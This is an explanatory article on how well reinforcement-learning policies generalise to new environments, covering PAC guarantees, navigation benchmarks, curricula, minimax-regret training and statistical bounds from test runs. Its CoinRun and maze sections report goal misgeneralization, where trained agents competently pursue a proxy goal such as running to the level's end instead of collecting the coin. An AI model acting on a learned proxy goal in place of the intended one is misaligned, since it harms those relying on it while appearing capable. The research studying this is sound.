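# Provable guarantees and empirical success for reinforcement learning in new environments

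## Policies, new environments and what a guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error, without being given the right action for each situation. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next.

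Engineers usually train a policy in one set of environments and use it in another. A drone trained in simulated rooms has to fly in real ones, and a driverless car will eventually reach a street that wasn't in its training data. Two kinds of evidence help predict whether the policy will work in new environments. Empirical success is good measured performance in the environments where the policy was tested. A guarantee is a proved statement about untested environments that is valid if certain assumptions hold.

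### One robot in a cluttered room

In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained a 56-gram drone to cross a room full of obstacles. The simulated room is 22 metres square, with the goal on the far side. The obstacles, starting point and initial heading change from run to run.

At each moment the policy receives an observation, which here consists of three successive 64 × 64 images from an event camera (a sensor that registers only changes in brightness), the direction of the goal, the drone's speed and its rate of turn. A neural network with 1.1 million adjustable parameters turns the observation into an action, in this case a forward speed and a turning rate, about 13 times a second. One complete run, called a rollout, ends when the drone comes within a metre of the goal, hits something,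 leaves the room or runs out of time.

The reward is 30 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every metre of progress towards it, minus 10 for a crash. Some smaller terms discourage flying close to obstacles. A drone that flies three metres towards the goal and then hits a pillar still scores higher than one that hovers at the start. This is reasonable because the reward is meant to get learning started, and a drone that never moves learns nothing. But a high reward does not necessarily mean a safe flight, so judging a finished policy requires a simpler score.

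In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) assign each rollout a cost between 0 and 1. For obstacle avoidance, the natural choice is 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise. They write E for the environment, meaning anything external to the robot that affects the rollout, such as the obstacle field, gusts of wind, or the object a robot arm has to grasp. In their basic set-up, E also includes the starting position and every other source of randomness, so a policy π and an environment E together determine the rollout and therefore its cost, C(π; E).

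### The average cost and the expected cost

Suppose there is some distribution D over environments, a way in which the world deals out rooms, with some kinds of room more common than others. Two quantities then need separate names:

$$\hat{C}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(\pi; E_i) \qquad\qquad C_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim D}\,[\,C(\pi; E)\,]$$

The left side is the average cost over N sampled environments, and the right side is the expected cost, which is the average over every environment D could produce, weighted by probability.

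The average cost can be computed by running or simulating the policy in those N environments and averaging the results. Ou and colleagues tested their drone in 30 simulated layouts that it had not trained in, and it reached the goal in 25. If a failure has a cost of 1 and a success has a cost of 0, the average is 5/30, or about 0.17. The expected cost can't be computed this way, because nobody can write down D. Majumdar and colleagues call it unrealistic to specify a distribution over all possible environment geometries, and assume only that examples from D are available. But the expected cost is the one that matters to a buyer or a bystander, whose room will almost certainly not be among the 30.

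The average cost in the N environments can differ from the expected cost in new ones by chance, since a small sample may happen to contain easy rooms. If the policy trained in those N environments, the average may also be low partly because training adjusted the policy to do well there, perhaps by exploiting quirks of those particular rooms. The difference between performance in training environments and in new ones is called the generalization gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a small gap doesn't by itself make a policy good, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

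Most statistical arguments that infer a policy's expected performance in new environments from its average performance in sampled ones need the samples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each environment must be drawn from the same distribution D, and no draw may influence another. Thirty flights through one room count as only one draw, because they all use the same environment. Thirty rooms that someone picked because they looked manageable don't meet the requirement either, because they weren't drawn from D.

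In reinforcement learning, each action influences what the robot senses next, so the data within a run are strongly correlated. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, list this among the features that set the field apart. The correlation breaks the independence assumption behind classical bounds, a problem that Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, address by modelling the dependence explicitly. Majumdar and colleagues use a simpler method and treat a whole environment as a single data point. A nine-second crossing by the Delft drone contains some 120 decisions but adds only one to N, so data become scarce very quickly.

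### The same room, a new room, a different kind of room

"It worked in testing" can describe three quite different situations, and Kirk and colleagues organise their survey around them.

The robot may face the same environment again. Much classical reinforcement learning research works like this, training and scoring a policy on the same video game. Success then shows that the policy has mastered or memorised that game.

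The environment may instead be new but come from the same distribution. In Procgen, a set of video games with levels generated from random seeds, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range of levels the generator can produce. The generator stays the same between training and testing, as i.i.d. sampling assumes, and the expected cost C_D applies to this case.

Finally, the environment may come from a different distribution. The standard case in robotics is moving from simulation to reality. The Delft drone trained in a simulator that draws only the edges of objects. Its 30 test layouts came from a second simulator with realistic light, so both the rooms and the images differed from those in training. When Ou and colleagues added floor markings and wall panels to the same layouts, successes fell from 25 to 21. The drone then completed 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of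 6 flights in three real obstacle courses of increasing difficulty.

All of these tests were zero-shot, meaning that the policy had no practice in the new environment. Kirk and colleagues' stricter definition also rules out any data from the test environment. The drone meets this condition. Its makers tuned five simulator settings to a ten-second recording from the real camera, but they made the recording by hand in an office, not on any of the courses.

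There is no general answer to how much the new distribution may differ, and at the extreme the question stops making sense. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has learned long division and now has to navigate. What it knows is irrelevant to the new task, whichever learning algorithm is used.

### Two probabilities in one sentence

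Guarantees about new environments often take a form like "at least 95% success on average, with 99% confidence". The two percentages measure different things, and a small example shows where each comes from.

Suppose a drone with a finished policy is tested in 90 rooms drawn from D, none used in its training, and crosses them all. If its true success rate were 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%, and the chance would be smaller still for any lower rate. So if a tester claims "at least 95%" only when a drone crosses all 90 rooms, a drone whose true rate is below 95% has less than a 1% chance of receiving that claim.

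The 95% means that, if the announcement is true, the drone will fail in no more than one new room in twenty, on average. The 99% limits the chance that the 90 rooms already drawn were misleadingly easy. If a thousand laboratories each had a drone with a true success rate of 94%, about four of them would happen to draw 90 rooms that their drone can cross, and would honestly but wrongly announce 95%. The confidence level is usually written 1 − δ, where δ, here 0.01, is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee false.

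The calculation does not show a 99% chance that the drone's success rate is above 95%. That chance would depend on how good such drones tend to be, which the 90 flights don't measure.

Guarantees of this type are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) explains that *probably* refers to the confidence level and *approximately* to the risk that remains in a new environment even when the guarantee holds.

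### Four forms of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for statements that have little in common beyond having a proof. Four forms matter for learned policies.

A guarantee can bound the **average cost over a distribution of environments, at a stated confidence**. An example is "In new rooms from the same distribution, the drone will crash in at most 12% of crossings on average, with 99% confidence." The 90-room test gives a guarantee of this form, and so do PAC-Bayes bounds, which can use the training environments themselves as evidence.

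An average crash rate can hide differences between environments. Five crashes per hundred crossings may mean that every room carries a 5% risk, or that one room in twenty always causes a crash and the rest are safe. The difference matters to an owner who flies in only one building. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore bound the share of environments in which the policy meets a standard that the user chooses. They illustrate this with a robot on a short track that has to survive five steps, with a probability p of slipping at each, so that it succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵. The value of p varies from track to track. From 250 sampled tracks and a thousand runs on each, they computed a lower limit, at 99% confidence, on the share of tracks where the success rate clears any given threshold. Because they had chosen the distribution of p themselves, they could check the limit, and it was slightly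 below the true share.

Some guarantees are about how often a warning or prediction will be right, such as "an alarm will sound before at least 95% of crashes." Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the margin around a prediction, produces guarantees of this kind. They don't limit the number of crashes, so a policy that crashes often can still have a reliable alarm.

**Safety in every case inside a model.** An example is "If the wind stays below 5 metres per second and the distance sensor is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres, the drone will not touch an obstacle." This guarantee covers every case that meets these conditions, so it involves no probability and does not depend on D. Reachability analysis aims for this kind of guarantee, as do safety filters, which use a model to work out what could go wrong and override the policy in time.

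*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports tests of a verified safety filter on a real indoor robot. With the filter on, the robot had no collisions in 18 runs; with it off, the collision rate was 27.8%. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. The proof covers collisions but not whether the robot reaches its goal, and it assumes that the safety sensors are properly calibrated.

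**Near-optimal learning inside one fixed environment.** A guarantee for one fixed environment could be that, after enough practice runs in a warehouse, a robot will, with 99% probability, have a policy almost as good as the best one available to it there. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact condition: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's value (its expected total reward) is no more than ε below the value of the best policy in the class the learner may choose from. If every policy in the class is poor, a poor policy can satisfy the condition.

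"Enough practice" can also mean a very large number of samples. In the worst case, that number grows with the smallest of three quantities: the number of possible action sequences, the number of policies in the class, and the number of state-action combinations. For a robot with a camera, all three are usually enormous.

This fourth form is the most likely to mislead in a discussion of new environments. Much of reinforcement learning theory consists of results like it, which carry the same PAC label but don't cover performance in a different environment. Majumdar and colleagues explicitly distinguish the standard theory, in which a learner improves through repeated interaction with a single environment, from their own setting, in which a policy has to perform immediately in an environment it has never encountered.

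### If the assumptions hold

Every example above depends on assumptions, whether or not it states them. The 95% guarantee holds if the rooms are independent draws from one distribution and the drone will fly in rooms from that same distribution. If either assumption fails, the theorem is still correct but no longer applies. The drone may still fly well, but without a proven guarantee.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Kirk and colleagues consider it almost certainly impossible to prove anything about performance in new environments if we know only that the training and test environments belong to the same collection, because it is easy to construct collections in which the training environments provide no information about the others. A guarantee therefore applies to a robot only if its conditions describe the place where the robot will work. The most common approach in robotics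 is to train in simulation and deploy in the real world. Schnitzer and colleagues' certificates do not yet cover this move, which they list as future work.

Empirical success comes with no such list, which makes it easier to obtain and harder to interpret. The Delft drone succeeded in 14 of 17 real flights, which is good evidence that it can cross cluttered rooms, but its makers state no guarantee. Empirical evidence can also be very thin. *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes ten trials of a wheeled robot trained only in simulation, with success rates of 60% indoors and 40% outdoors, and presents them as a proof of concept. Most of the failures were collisions with kinds of obstacles the robot had not encountered before, including a small square curb.

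## How well learned policies do in environments they were not trained in

Researchers have tested learned policies in thousands of new environments, and the best policies succeeded in nearly all of them. These results are the strongest evidence for trusting empirical success, whereas ten trials of a wheeled robot are weak evidence. In each of the large tests, researchers had trained the policy in a large and varied collection of environments.

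### Training on many kinds of map

The simplest version is domain randomization. A designer sets a range for each feature of the simulator that may vary, such as the number and position of obstacles. Before every training run, the computer draws a random value for each feature, and the policy trains in the resulting environment. A habit that works in only a few layouts, like turning left after two metres, soon loses more reward than it gains, while steering away from anything close keeps earning reward because it depends on what the layouts have in common.

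Randomly drawn environments rarely have structure. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) points out that blocks placed at random are unlikely to line up into walls. Engineers who want corridors therefore write procedural map generators, programs that build a new map from a random seed by following construction rules.

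*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) compares four environment generators for an indoor robot that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. The "sparse" generator scatters obstacles in open space, and the "maze" generator builds right-angled corridors with dead ends. The "graph" generator joins random points with passages that meet at odd angles. Wave Function Collapse (WFC) fits tiles together under rules about which tiles may be neighbours, and produces layouts such as warehouses and caverns.

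Four specialist policies each trained on maps from a single generator, and a fifth policy trained on an equal mixture of those maps. Every policy trained for 100 million steps, or about 116 days of simulated driving. Each then attempted 1,000 new maps from every generator, and the whole procedure ran three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average share of maps on which the robot reached its goal.

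| Tested on | Sparse specialist | Maze specialist | Graph specialist | WFC specialist | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse maps | 99.5% | 84.6% | 93.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Mazes | 3.3% | 75.1% | 50.9% | 58.9% | 76.7% |
| Graph maps | 49.6% | 65.5% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| WFC maps | 50.5% | 41.9% | 80.4% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Average of the four | 50.7% | 66.8% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 91.5% |

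The policy trained only on sparse maps almost never failed on new sparse maps, but in mazes it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall in 96.7% of runs. The policy trained only on mazes transferred much better to sparse maps, though it approached the goal at a speed suited to corridors, overshot, and sometimes circled until time ran out.

Training on a mix of maps barely reduced the policy's performance. The mixed policy beat the policies trained only on mazes or only on graphs on their own maps, and came within 0.4 percentage points of the other two specialists on theirs. It did worst in mazes, where it ran out of time in 19.1% of runs. Leaving a dead end requires driving away from the goal for a while, and a policy that reacts to its last few laser scans can't plan that detour.

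In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues gave the policy directions from A*, a standard algorithm that finds a short route on a map. The policy received the headings of the next five half-metre segments of the route as extra inputs, called subgoals. Its mean success rate was 98.9%, compared with 90.2% for a similar policy without subgoals, and it reached at least 97% on every generator. However, A* needs a map, which a robot entering an unfamiliar building may not have.

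Learning still helped when a planner supplied the route, because the policy could adjust its speed. A hand-written controller that followed the same routes at a fixed 1 metre per second succeeded on 96.8% of maps, but at 2 metres per second it succeeded on only 24.9% because it couldn't brake for tight passages. The learned policy could travel at up to 3 metres per second, slowed down where it had to, and finished in about half the time of the slow controller.

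The policies also worked on a real robot without further training. The mixed policy crossed a laboratory arena containing tables, traffic cones and footballs, none of which had appeared in simulation. In a maze-like course, the sparse specialist hit the dividing wall, and the mixed policy failed after driving into the same dead end twice. A version with a memory layer left the dead end and reached the goal. Jestel and colleagues describe individual runs and give no success rates, so the runs show that transfer is possible but not how often it works.

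### Curricula that get harder

Domain randomization trains a policy as much on easy environments as on useful ones. A curriculum instead selects environments based on what the policy can already do.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, used a 15 × 15 grid world with up to 60 blocks. Training starts in an empty room. Each time the policy's average score passes a threshold, the program adds one to five blocks, until the room holds 60. The program runs many such sequences of rooms in parallel, and if the policy is stuck for too long in one, it abandons that sequence and starts another. A second stage concentrates practice where the policy seems to have most left to learn, but the grid-world training ended before this stage began.

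The finished policy solved 99.4% of 1,000 random layouts, and domain randomization reached 95.0%, so the methods differed little on random layouts. They differed more on ten difficult mazes designed by hand, where the new curriculum averaged 98% and two earlier ones averaged about 80%.

The same method did less well with a simulated two-legged walker, and its results depended heavily on the test terrains. On five standard families of difficult terrain, the walker scored about 90% of the maximum on a normalised scale. On 1,000 terrains drawn uniformly from the full range of settings, it solved 11%, compared with 1% for domain randomization.

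### Unseen scenes and unseen objects

Generalist robot policies are large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) took a policy that could already pick up household objects in about 30% of attempts on their training tasks, and trained it further with reinforcement learning in simulated homes. They varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 144, with each task using one object in one scene.

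Training on a single task improved the policy's performance on that task but made it worse at handling unseen objects. Training on more tasks raised success by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes with familiar objects, and by up to 39 points with new objects. The gains were largest when the learning algorithm also trained a critic, a second network that estimates how well an action will turn out. Training the policy only to imitate successful attempts produced much smaller gains in these new settings.

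The kind of variety mattered as well as the amount. Practising with more objects helped in new scenes too, but practising in more scenes hardly helped with new objects. Some results also got worse with practice. The method with the best average ended at 12% on wine bottles, well below the policy's level before practice. Korniak and colleagues ran these experiments in simulation. On a second benchmark, whose tasks differ much more from one another, they found forgetting but no comparable transfer.

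### Layouts and cues

Success on this scale shows only what a policy has already done. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes demonstrated capability from reliability, which a robot needs in conditions that nobody arranged for it. The known failures suggest why a policy can demonstrate capability without being reliable.

One cause of failure is overfitting to the training layouts. Kirk and colleagues describe policies that fail when researchers change only the random seed that sets up the environment. A policy trained on few layouts can memorise sequences of actions, and training on more layouts usually prevents this. The sparse specialist failed for a different reason. It handled new sparse maps almost perfectly, so it hadn't memorised individual maps, and training on more sparse maps would not have taught it about corridors.

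A policy can also rely on a cue that happened to predict success in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so no amount of practice in those mazes could have taught it which one the designer cared about.

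It is hard to predict which cue a policy will learn to follow. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, then tested which objects they chose in 276 new pairings. In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem.

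### CoinRun and the wrong goal

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents can handle new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the hazards skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin, because both led to the same behaviour during training.

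They call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. Their definition refers only to behaviour. It requires that the reward in the new environment is low and that, on average over the agent's paths τ,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The left side is the probability of the path under a mixture of reward-seeking agents, and the right side is its probability under a mixture of arbitrary fixed policies. An agent that gets stuck or moves aimlessly would fail this test, which would count as a loss of capability. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than a loss of capability, since a competent agent can pursue the wrong goal much more effectively.

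To find out what the agent was pursuing, researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent went through the wall in all 114 runs in which it reached it. The critic trained with the agent gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall, so the agent and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

At first the problem seemed easy to fix, since placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

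Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, later repeated the original training and found that the agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. This was only slightly more often than a program that just kept moving or jumping to the right, which collected it in 55.5%. Their company's own method reached 71.7%, but this was not a zero-shot test, because the method gathers unrewarded images from the new levels, proposes two possible goals, asks a person to choose one, and continues training on those levels.

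Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested what share of training levels must distinguish the intended goal from a proxy for the agent to learn the intended goal. In one of their games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. With domain randomization, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar game with cheese and a dish, 1% was enough, so the 2% figure from CoinRun evidently does not apply to every game.

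Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in a share α of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner then has an average score at most α below the best possible. In practice, training only gets within some ε of the best possible average, so it can produce this policy if α is no larger than ε. In deployment, where the cheese may nearly always be elsewhere, the same policy fails in nearly every level.

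An agent's training history also affects its behaviour. Brown and Young retrained many of their agents to reach a second object, and the agents kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. In 89.7% of held-out pairs of objects, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Developers might eventually be able to predict such behaviour, but the evidence so far comes from toy mazes.

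### Minimax regret

Rare levels have little effect on an average, so training could search for them deliberately. One way is to have a second program build the environments in which the policy does worst. Dennis and colleagues show that this fails because the easiest way to defeat the policy is to wall off the goal, and the policy learns nothing from a maze it can't solve.

They propose to maximise regret instead, the difference between the best achievable score in an environment and the score the policy gets there. Writing U for expected total reward and θ for the settings that define an environment, training aims at

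$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)\Big].$$

A policy has zero regret in an impossible maze, because no other policy could do better. Its regret is high in environments that it can't solve but another policy could.

The best achievable score is usually unknown, so the PAIRED algorithm trains a second agent to estimate it. A builder program lays out a maze, and both agents attempt it. The builder and the second agent are each rewarded with the second agent's score minus the first's, and the first agent loses that amount. The builder gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve. If faster solutions score higher, the builder does best with the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, so the mazes get harder as the first agent improves.

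The guarantee assumes that training reaches a Nash equilibrium of this contest, where no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If the builder and second agent are also doing the best they jointly can, the first agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret. If, in addition, a clear gap in reward separates success from failure and some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then the first agent's trained policy also succeeds in all of them.

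Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a version for policies that come close to minimizing worst-case regret. If a policy sees the whole level and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, it scores within ε of the best possible under any mixture of the available levels. The minimum is zero because such a policy can in principle act optimally in every level. A regret of at most ε in the worst mixture therefore means a regret of at most ε in every mixture, which rules out the corner policy however rare the levels where it fails were at the start.

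The guarantees depend on training reaching equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. In their tests, PAIRED solved 40% of trials in one hand-designed labyrinth and 18% in a harder maze, where domain randomization solved none. This is an advance, but a policy at equilibrium would have solved every solvable maze that the builder could produce.

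Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, consider convergence unlikely when the policy and the adversary are both neural networks, because little theory covers such problems. They offer a method that provably converges to a point where neither side can gain much by a small adjustment. Their adversary doesn't build levels and only changes how often each level in a fixed, finite set comes up. In their experiments, however, they dropped some of the proof's conditions because performance was better without them, so the proof doesn't cover the policies they tested. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still states the guarantee on the condition that training converges.

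In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show that once worst-case regret is as low as it can get, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the policy can't improve any further. Learning then stalls, even if the policy could still improve on other levels.

Practical methods also have to estimate regret, often from the best score seen so far in a level. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested learned the intended goal when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished it from other goals, while domain randomization failed to learn it. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than domain randomization because its regret estimates were poor.

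Even at equilibrium, the guarantee would cover only environments that the builder's settings can describe. For example, if the settings allow only opaque walls, the guarantee would not cover environments with glass doors.

Measured success rates don't come with even a conditional guarantee of this kind. The sparse specialist succeeded on 99.5% of 1,000 new sparse maps, a large enough sample to give a fairly tight confidence interval for other sparse maps. Without an assumption about how sparse maps and mazes are related, that result implies nothing about mazes, where the same policy reached its goal 3.3% of the time. Similarly, Jestel and colleagues tested the mixed policy only on the four kinds of map it had trained on, so its 91.5% success rate guarantees nothing about a fifth kind.

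## What test runs alone can establish

The 90-room test gives a guarantee without any theory of how the policy learned, and the same method also works when the policy fails some of the tests. The tester runs a finished policy once in each of n environments drawn from D, counts the failures, and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate across all the environments D could produce. The method works for a neural network, a hand-written controller or a human pilot because it uses only the outcomes.

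### From a count of failures to a bound

Call the unknown failure rate p. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer in n runs is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly i failures, which is the number of ways to place i failures among n runs times the probability of any one arrangement. The sum shrinks as p grows, because a policy that fails more often is less likely to produce so few failures. The tester raises p until the sum falls to δ. That value of p is the bound, and the tester can say with confidence 1 − δ that the true failure rate is no higher.

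As with the 90 rooms, the announcement is false only if the sample was misleadingly easy. At the true failure rate, the probability of getting a count low enough to cause a false announcement is below δ. Statisticians call the bound exact because it holds for any number of runs and doesn't use a bell-curve approximation.

The Delft drone failed in 5 of 30 simulated layouts, or 17%. If those layouts were independent draws, its failure rate in such layouts is at most 32%, with 95% confidence. For a policy that fails on 5 of 1,000 new maps, the corresponding limit is about 1.05%.

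With no failures at all, only the first term of the sum is left, and the tester needs

$$(1-p)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

Because −ln(1 − p) is never smaller than p, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so a tester needs about 3/p runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below p. At 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/p. For a 5% failure rate at 99% confidence, this gives 93 rooms, slightly more than the 90 that the exact formula requires.

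### What twenty perfect runs are worth

Many robot demonstrations have fewer than twenty runs, and even twenty successes in twenty runs are compatible with a policy that fails in one room out of eight, a success rate of 87.5%. The usual two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% risk of error evenly between its upper and lower ends, puts the success rate between 83.2% and 100%. The lower end is 0.025^(1/20), the rate at which twenty straight successes would have a probability of 2.5%. A tester who only wants a lower limit can assign the whole 5% to it, which raises the limit to 86.1%.

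Comparing two policies takes many more runs, because both measurements are noisy. Suppose one policy succeeds in 60% of environments and another in 70%. With n runs each, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.67/√n. After 20 runs each, that is 15 percentage points, more than the difference itself, so the policy that scores higher often does so by chance. By the standard formula, a test needs 356 runs per policy to detect the real difference in 80% of cases while raising a false alarm in 5% of cases when the policies are equal.

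To show a failure rate below one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. The Delft drone takes nine seconds per crossing, so it would have to fly continuously for 312 days, with each crossing in a different room. If it crashed once, the tester would need 4.7 million runs in total.

### What breaks the calculation

Repeated runs in one room sample only that room, so a tester who treats them as independent evidence about new rooms can miss a serious danger. Suppose a drone is certain to crash in one room in ten and is safe in the others. Ninety crossings, each in a different room, would have less than a 0.01% chance of missing all the dangerous rooms. If the tester instead made nine crossings in each of ten rooms, that chance would be 35%. The Delft drone's 17 real flights took place on three courses, so as evidence about new courses they are closer to three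 runs than to 17.

Hand-picked test sites aren't draws from D either. If an engineer chose rooms that seemed fair, the bound covers at most the rooms that engineer would consider fair. Looking for difficult rooms is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary rooms, because nobody knows how common the difficult ones are.

The calculation also fails if the tester uses the same results to choose a policy and to certify it. Suppose training has saved 200 versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 94%, and their results are independent of one another. The chance that a given version crosses all 90 rooms is about 0.4%, but the chance that at least one of the 200 does is 53%. More often than not, the tester would therefore wrongly announce "at least 95%, with 99% confidence" for the version that did best. The remedy that takes fewer test runs is to test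 the winner again in 90 new rooms. The tester can instead divide δ by the number of candidates, which raises the requirement from 90 rooms to 194 and makes the bound valid for all 200 versions at once. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this second idea to cases where training chooses among infinitely many policies.

Finally, a test result applies only to the exact policy tested. Retraining produces a different policy, and so does a software update meant to fix one of the failures. The update may well be an improvement, but to get the same guarantee for it, a tester has to start counting test runs from zero again, unless there is a proof that the change can't cause new failures.

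### Stopping early without cheating

Real trials take substantial resources, including time, equipment, energy and the human effort of supervising and resetting the robot (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, in *Physical AI*). This can tempt experimenters to check results as they come in and stop when they look good, or to add runs when they don't.

The formulas above assume that the number of runs is fixed in advance, so it is a mistake to extend a test after seeing a failure. Suppose a tester plans three million runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.7 million runs, the number required when one failure is allowed. The policy now has two chances to pass. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, and more extensions would raise it further.

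Sequential tests are built to allow continuous checking. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE for deciding whether a new robot policy is better than an old one. The tester runs both policies, gives each run a score between 0 and 1, and keeps a running number X that starts at 1. After the n-th pair of runs, the update is

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[\,1 + \xi\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\,\bigr],$$

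where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old one's, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the procedure sets using earlier results only.

X behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting on the new policy. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the factor in brackets averages 1 or less, so the bets make no profit on average. The gambler then has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20, however long the game lasts. The tester can therefore check X after every pair of runs and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false claim. With ξ fixed at 0.5, for example, eight pairs in which the new policy succeeds and the old one fails would be enough, if the opposite never happened.

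Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to data from more than 4,500 real robot runs and 2,000 simulated ones. It needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests of a fixed size and up to 50% fewer than the best earlier sequential methods, which accept only pass-or-fail results. The leading one is STEP, from 2025. Part of the saving comes from partial credit. A pass-or-fail test counts both a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves as failures, but N-SCORE can distinguish them. The savings depend on how different the policies are. When two policies are nearly equal, a sequential test may run to its limit without reaching a decision.

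A sequential comparison establishes less than a bound does, because it shows only which of two policies is better, and the better one may still be dangerous. Early stopping can't reduce the three million runs needed to establish a failure rate below one in a million, because the 3/p rule already gives the number needed when no run fails.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers knew about this limit long before learned policies were common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software for systems such as aircraft controls, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand machines running in parallel.

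They also examined two possible ways around the problem. One was to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, and extrapolate it, but they concluded that this still requires far too much testing when the target rate is so low.

The other was redundancy. Suppose two separately written programs each fail in one run out of a thousand, and an accident happens only if both fail together. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is one in a million, and about 3,000 clean runs of each program seem enough to show it. Without assuming independence, testing can confirm that rate only by running the pair three million times. Butler and Finelli had reason to doubt the assumption, because in experiments, separately written versions of the same program had tended to fail on the same inputs. Two neural networks trained on similar data could easily have the same weakness.

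Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) does the corresponding calculation for driverless cars, using miles instead of runs. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour.

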